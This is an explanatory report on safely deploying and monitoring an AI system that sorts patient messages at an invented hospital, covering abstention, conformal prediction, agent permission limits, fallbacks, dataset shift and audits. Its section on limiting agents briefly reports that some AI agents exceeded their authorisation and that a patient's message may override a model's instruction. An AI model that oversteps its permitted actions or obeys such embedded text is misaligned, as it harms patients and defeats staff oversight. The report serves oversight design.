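Abstention means the software gives no answer on some cases and sends them to a person. It could make partial review safer, because nurses would read the doubtful messages instead of a random half.

A system should abstain when its confidence is low and when a case looks unlike anything in its training data. These need separate checks, because a model can report high confidence on a kind of message that was absent from its training data. Simple rules can send many unusual cases to a person, including messages with photographs, which the task description excludes. Software can also measure how much a new message differs from those in the hospital's own test, which is useful when the supplier won't disclose the training data.

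Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its answers. In a trial with 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The system is a good candidate for acting alone because it looks for one disease and rejects photographs that are too poor to read. The disease also usually progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch a case it missed, whereas a patient with a heart attack who is put in the routine queue can't wait for a later check.

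**Conformal prediction** is a way to set when the system abstains so that errors stay below a chosen rate. The usual form, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives each case a set of possible labels that contains the right one with, say, 99% probability. If the set contains both "urgent" and "routine", a person decides.

The invented hospital could use a version that looks only at urgent messages. The software would first have to give a score instead of a bare label, such as the share of "urgent" answers in 20 runs. The hospital then takes these steps:

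1. It runs the software on 400 urgent messages that played no part in building it.
2. It ranks the 400 by score and takes the fourth-lowest score as the cut-off.
3. It lets a new message go unread only if its score is below the cut-off. Nurses read everything else.

If a new urgent message comes from the same source as the 400, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the lowest four places, which has a probability of at most 4/401, or about 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, which makes the method attractive for an opaque system.

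An error rate of 1% would still leave 29 urgent messages a year unread, more than the 10 the hospital can tolerate. Using the lowest score in the sample as the cut-off reduces the chance of missing an urgent message to 1/401, or about 7 messages a year. However, that figure is an average over all the samples of 400 that the hospital might have drawn. With the sample it has, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or 22 messages a year, which matches the rule of three for 400 successes.

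The guarantee also doesn't cover how much work the method saves. If just one of the 400 urgent messages was a cheerful note about indigestion that scored close to zero, hardly any message will score below it, so the nurses will have to read almost everything.

The guarantee no longer holds when new messages stop resembling the old ones. This could happen in a heatwave, after a software update, or when the hospital closes a telephone line and sicker patients start writing instead. The hospital needs monitoring to detect such changes. Even while the guarantee holds, it applies to urgent messages overall, not to each group of patients. The hospital can set a separate cut-off for each large group if it has enough urgent messages from that group. If clinicians wrongly labelled some urgent messages "routine" in the test, the method gives no protection for similar messages.

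### Limits on agents

An agent that can change appointments must be accurate, but it also needs limits on what it can do. AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. A hospital should therefore enforce its limits in the surrounding software rather than rely on an instruction such as "do not cancel urgent appointments", which the model may fail to follow or a patient's message may override.

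**Least access** means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that rearranges clinic visits needs to see the diary and the urgency of each referral, but not psychiatric notes, and it doesn't need to be able to prescribe. It should have its own account instead of borrowing a doctor's, so that the record system can block any command outside those permissions. Limiting the agent's speed also reduces how many changes staff must check after a fault. If a fault starts at 6 p.m. and staff discover it at 8 a.m., an agent limited to ten changes an hour will have made at most 140, which a clerk could check in a morning.

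Reversible actions are safer to delegate, but many stop being reversible after a while. Staff can restore a cancelled appointment until another patient takes the slot. The hospital could make the agent hold the slot for a day before releasing it, without messaging the patient in the meantime, because nobody can undo the effect of telling someone not to come. Similarly, staff can cancel a drug order the agent has drafted until a nurse gives the drug.

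A clinician should confirm every order for a drug, a test or a discharge. The confirmation screen should show the exact command, with the patient's name, the drug and the dose, rather than the agent's summary, which may differ from it. Automation bias makes confirmation unreliable when there are too many requests, so it's better to require it only for actions that could hurt someone, and either block the agent from taking other actions or make them easy to undo.

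The log should contain every command, its result, the software version and the name of whoever confirmed the command. A separate system has to keep the log so that the agent can't alter it. If a patient misses an urgent visit, staff can then find out whether the agent moved the visit and which other patients' visits it moved for the same reason.

### Working without the software

Every stage needs a fallback, a procedure that staff follow when the software is unavailable, is switched off or gives an uncertain result. ECRI (2026), an American patient safety organisation, ranked being unprepared for "digital darkness" second among the year's health technology hazards, after the misuse of AI chatbots. Digital darkness is a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information.

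On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Tully and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to see which hospital services had stopped responding. Of 2,232 American hospitals with usable measurements, 759 (34%) had disruptions. In total, 1,098 services went down, and the researchers identified 239 of them as directly involved in patient care. The scans could not show whether patients were harmed, and some of the services may have failed for other reasons. But the study shows that many hospitals can lose systems at the same time, when neighbouring hospitals and the supplier's support staff may be unable to help.

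The invented hospital should plan for two failures. If only the sorter stops, the nurses can read the inbox in order of arrival, provided the website can deliver messages without the sorter and staff can switch to this order without the supplier. If the whole record system stops, the nurses can't see the messages. The hospital should then use the website to tell patients to telephone, and it needs paper forms, a printed telephone list and someone to answer the extra calls. It also needs a recent copy of essential patient information on a computer that works without the network.

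The fallback depends on having enough nurses to read every message. Reading 400 messages takes 400 minutes. If the hospital moved to partial review and kept only enough nurses to read 200 a day, each day without the sorter would add 200 unread messages to the queue, including about 4 urgent ones. The hospital therefore can't cut staff by the full reading time the software saves, unless it can call the extra nurses back within the hour.

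The unannounced drills in the safety case should include nights and busy Mondays, to test whether the plan works with the staff on duty then. Each drill should continue through the return to normal operation, when staff have to enter the paper notes and check that no messages from the outage remain unlabelled in an old queue.

Nurses also have to remember how to sort messages themselves, and they might not, given that polyp detection among Polish doctors fell after AI arrived. The hospital could switch the labels off for one shift a week, chosen at random. The nurses would practise, new staff would learn the task, and clinicians could compare the nurses' unaided decisions with those from the months before the software came. If the nurses began to miss more, the hospital would need to give them more practice before giving the software more authority.

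## Watching the system after it goes live

Before the invented hospital relies on its sorter, staff test it on past messages, run it silently and hand over the work in stages. The results cover one version of the software and the patients who wrote in during that period. If either changes, the sorter may miss urgent messages more often while still appearing to work normally.

### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

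In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the excess alerts to dataset shift, which occurs when the data a model receives no longer matches the data it was built on. The paper argues that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising false alarms.

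In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the sepsis model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

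Some of that rise could have happened even if the model was working perfectly. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether the other 410 alerts a day were false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people.

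The pause was defensible either way, because nurses had 43% more alerts to answer during an emergency, and the hospital's response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis. Counting alerts can quickly show that something has changed, but somebody has to examine patients' records to find out what.

### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives examples of changes in technology, patients and behaviour that can make a model fail, many of which have nothing to do with the model itself. When the United States switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, 1 in 6 diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell in frequency by more than 20% in insurance claims covering more than 18 million adults. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data software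 changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements differently. Laboratories also introduced a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. A positive result on the old test almost always meant a heart attack, but the new test can be positive for other reasons.

A model can also perform worse on different patients. One that predicted the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital that served poorer patients. A hospital that merges with another may see a similar drop.

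Changes in staff behaviour are harder to spot. For up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. A doctor who orders a blood test at 3 a.m. is probably worried. If the hospital makes that test routine at night, the model may give high scores to patients nobody is worried about. The invented hospital could cause a similar problem by limiting messages to 30 words, because patients might leave out the detail that distinguishes a heart attack from indigestion.

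A supplier's update can change the sorter's labels even if the messages stay the same. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of American hospitals used AI in 2025. Among those using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from their record-system supplier, but only 29% had developed any themselves. Most hospitals therefore depend on another organisation to tell them when a model changes.

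Experts disagree about whether an AI system's performance will inevitably decline. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tell users to expect decline even in models that never change. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls it a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but warns that this figure doesn't predict how many pathology tools will get worse. A hospital therefore has to measure its own system's performance over time.

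### When success looks like failure

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors treat the flagged patients and keep their blood pressure up, the warnings look like false alarms.

Suppose the model flags 200 patients, of whom 40 would develop low blood pressure without treatment, and misses another 10 who do develop it. Its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 20%. If treatment prevents half of the 40 cases, the records will contain 20 cases among flagged patients and 10 among the rest. Sensitivity calculated from these records is 67% and positive predictive value is 10%, although the model is as good as before.

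Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

A harmful model can also look accurate. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients whose chance of survival a model puts at 10% or more. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient 9%, so the hospital withholds the machine and the patient dies, as predicted. After retraining on such deaths, the model puts the next patient's chance at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns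 that a model may do harm without losing accuracy, and that if it becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign that it is helping.

A hospital could hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them, but those patients might miss a useful warning. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the extra treatment that the model's output prompts. This worked in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can test whether that estimate accounts for every relevant difference between patients. The method also allows only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

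The invented hospital mostly avoids this problem because clinicians can judge a message's urgency from its text, which treatment doesn't change. It would face the problem if it counted a flag as correct only when the patient later went to the emergency department, since a patient who saw a doctor that morning might not need to go.

### What to monitor

| What to monitor | At the invented hospital | What it can miss |
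|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number, length and language of messages; share that arrive without the patient's diagnoses | The same words coming to mean something more serious |
| Outputs | Flags per day, messages without a label, flags after the last nurse has gone home | A rise in missed emergencies |
| Agreement with staff | How often nurses overrule each label | Mistakes that nurses also make, or have stopped checking for |
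| Outcomes | Urgent messages that audits find in the routine pile; routine-queue patients who reach the emergency department within two days | Rare failures, and patients who go to another hospital |

Simply counting how often a program runs can reveal problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. For two of them, weekly runs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems when radiologists complained that results were missing.

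Another Mayo program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing. The crashes seemed unrelated until an annual review examined the reports together and found that the program couldn't handle the large, finely sliced images that new scanners often produced. After each crash, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Wrong labels are harder to notice than crashes because they look like correct ones.

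Hospitals can use other models to check the system's output on each case. A Stanford HAI policy brief describes a monitoring system that compares a brain-bleed detector's output with that of five other models and flags cases where they disagree. The monitoring system doesn't need access to the detector's internal state, but it can't catch a mistake that all six models make.

Many hospitals monitor only some of their AI systems. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that in 2024, 79% evaluated or monitored predictive AI after introducing it, but ASTP (2025), the American government's health technology office, found that fewer did so for all or most of their models. Hospitals can't always rely on the makers to monitor these systems either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and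 colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools included a plan for monitoring after release.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a count over time, with a line at its usual average and limits on either side, often three standard deviations away. Points within the limits are probably ordinary variation, but a point outside them suggests a "special cause", such as a software update, that somebody should look for. Factories have long used the method, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to apply it to clinical AI.

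The invented sorter flags 46.8 messages on an average day. If the count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 7, the square root of 46.8, and the limits are about 26 and 67. An update that made the software wrongly flag 40% of non-urgent messages would push the count to 164, far outside the limits. But if the sorter's misses doubled from 12 a month to 24, the average would fall only from 46.8 to 46.4, a change too small to notice on the chart.

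A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart shows small, lasting changes better because it adds up each day's difference from the average. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites several uses of it with clinical AI. If the sorter began wrongly flagging 11% of non-urgent messages instead of 10%, the daily count would rise by about 4 and usually stay within the ordinary limits. After 30 days, the extra flags would total about 118, roughly three times the standard deviation of a 30-day total.

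A daily chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once every 370 days, so a hospital with 20 such charts should expect one about every 18 days. It will get more if it uses the same limits for busy Mondays and quiet Sundays.

### Statistical distance and SafeML

SafeML is a collection of methods for measuring how much a model's current inputs differ from its training data. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. For each type of input, the software stores a curve showing what share of the training data lies at or below each value. It then collects a batch of new inputs, draws the same kind of curve for them and measures the distance between the two curves.

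Suppose 60% of the messages in the invented hospital's original test had fewer than 50 words, but only 45% of this week's do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, so it is 0.15 if the gap is no larger at any other length. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in message length that would make the curves match, so it also reflects how much longer the messages have become.

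SafeML treats the model's output as trustworthy if the distance between incoming data and a reference set is below a threshold. If the distance is slightly above the threshold, the system can collect more data, and if it is well above, a person can take over. The method doesn't need access to the model's internal state. A hospital that can't get the supplier's training data would have to use its own test messages as the reference set.

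The batch size and threshold are hard to choose. If the hospital compares one day's 400 messages with a year's archive, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With a month's 12,000 messages, a gap of 1.3 points would be statistically significant, even if it made no difference to patients. Farhad and colleagues calculate the batch size from the difference they want to detect and base the initial threshold on how far misclassified test cases lie from the training data.

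SafeML has been tested on traffic signs and in simulated driving. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that used SafeML and switched to a safer mode when a road sign looked unfamiliar. Neither experiment shows how well the method would work on patients' messages.

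Distance measures can't detect when the right label for a message changes. Suppose a local clinic starts prescribing a drug that occasionally destroys white blood cells. Anyone taking it who gets a sore throat now needs a blood test the same day. Messages about sore throats look the same as before, so the distance stays small even though labelling some of them "routine" has become dangerous. The distance can also be large for harmless reasons, such as a week of messages about holiday opening hours. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

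### An audit that can't tell 12 misses from 24

Somebody has to read the messages the sorter marked "routine" to find out whether it is missing more patients. Radiologists would face the same task if AI reported normal chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should read a random sample of the X-rays the software marks as normal, because staff report too few incidents with medical devices for a hospital to rely on those reports.

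Suppose the invented hospital has moved to partial review, and its sorter's misses double from 12 a month to 24. A clinician audits a random 5% of the routine pile, about 530 messages a month, and recognises every miss she reads. She would find an average of 0.6 misses a month before the doubling and 1.2 after it. She would find none in 55% of months before the doubling and in 30% of months after it.

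If the hospital investigates whenever she finds three or more misses in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of ordinary months. After the misses double, the chance of an alarm is still only 12% a month, so the hospital will take about eight months on average to notice. By then, the sorter will have missed about 100 more patients than expected.

The table compares larger audits, at one minute per message. Each alarm level gives a false alarm in less than 2.5% of ordinary months.

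| Part of the routine pile | Hours a month | Average misses found, before and after | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm each month after misses double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 9 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 3 | 12% |
| Random 25% | 44 | 3 and 6 | 8 | 26% |
| Random 50% | 88 | 6 and 12 | 12 | 54% |
| All of it | 177 | 12 and 24 | 20 | 82% |
| Riskiest 10%, if it contains 60% of misses | 18 | 7.2 and 14.4 | 14 | 58% |

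The targeted audit in the last row detects the change slightly more often than reading a random half of the messages, and takes about a fifth of the time. The hospital might select messages that mention a new symptom or that the software labels differently on a second run. The 60% is invented, so a real hospital would have to check what share of its known misses fall into the selected group.

If the extra misses were all outside that group, as they might be with the sore throats, the targeted audit would find no more misses than before. The hospital should therefore also keep a small random audit, which won't detect a doubling quickly but gives every kind of miss some chance of being found.

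### Updates, and who may switch the system off

An update is easier to check than a change in patients because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same messages. *An Introduction to Natural Language Processing Techniques and Framework for Clinical Implementation* (2023) recommends repeating a fixed test at regular intervals. The invented hospital could run its 400 labelled urgent messages through the sorter every night. The sorter normally misses about 20 of them. If an update doubled the miss rate, the sorter would miss about 40 that night, and the hospital could notice the next morning instead of eight months later.

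Some labels will change by chance from one night to the next, so staff need to run the old version several times to learn how much variation is normal. The test messages should take the same route through the hospital's computers as real ones, or the test will miss faults along that route. The supplier shouldn't have the messages, because it could train the next version on them. Because the messages never change, even a perfect result doesn't show how the system will handle new kinds of patient.

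The hospital can also ask for version pinning, where the supplier keeps running a named version until the hospital agrees to change. Pinning stops silent updates to the model, but the contract should also cover the instructions and filters around the model, because changing those can alter the labels too. Suppliers eventually retire old versions and sometimes have to fix security faults quickly, so the hospital needs enough notice to run its tests, and a plan for working without the sorter if the tests aren't finished in time.

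*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a recorded version, a responsible person who approves it, an audit trail and a way to restore the old version. It also advises finding the cause of a decline in performance before retraining. Retraining wouldn't help the invented hospital if performance fell because its website had stopped sending patients' diagnoses.

The nurse in charge of a shift and the technician who receives the nightly test results should both be able to pause the sorter without the supplier's help. A committee of clinicians and technical staff can then decide whether to repair the software or withdraw it. At Michigan, such a committee switched off the sepsis model after the nurses complained. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for staff to report concerns and telling them what happened as a result, which should encourage them to report further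 concerns.

### What ECRI's survey can and can't show

One hospital may see a rare fault too seldom to recognise a pattern. If a failure happens once every five years at each hospital, 100 hospitals with the same software would see about 20 cases a year between them, but they could recognise the pattern only if they shared their reports.

In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors and near misses. The network has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a risk. ECRI says no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

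ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These figures are good evidence that such errors happen, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The survey counted people rather than outputs, so someone who saw one error in a million outputs and someone who saw 500 in a thousand would both answer "yes". Two colleagues could also be describing the same error. People who had seen an error may have been more willing to respond, while safety leaders may never hear about errors that doctors correct without reporting them.

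Because so many respondents were unsure, the share who had actually encountered a wrong output could be anywhere from 31% to 66%, even if every "yes" and "no" was correct. Even if the 124 respondents had been a random sample, chance could have moved the 31% by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

A larger collection of voluntary reports would have the same problem, since the number of reports depends on how hard people look, as it does with device recalls. To estimate a rate, each hospital would need to record:

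- the product, its version and its settings
- the input and output, without the patient's identity
- the correct output, and who decided what it was
- whether staff caught the error, how long that took and what happened to the patient
- how many outputs the system produced in the same period, and how many of them somebody checked.

People reporting a single incident often leave out the last item, but without it nobody can calculate a rate. A sorter that missed three emergencies in June could be excellent or terrible. If the invented hospital reported three misses in a random 25% of the month's routine messages, ECRI could estimate that the sorter had missed about 12 that month. Three is a small number, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35, but ECRI could combine this result with results from other hospitals using the same version.
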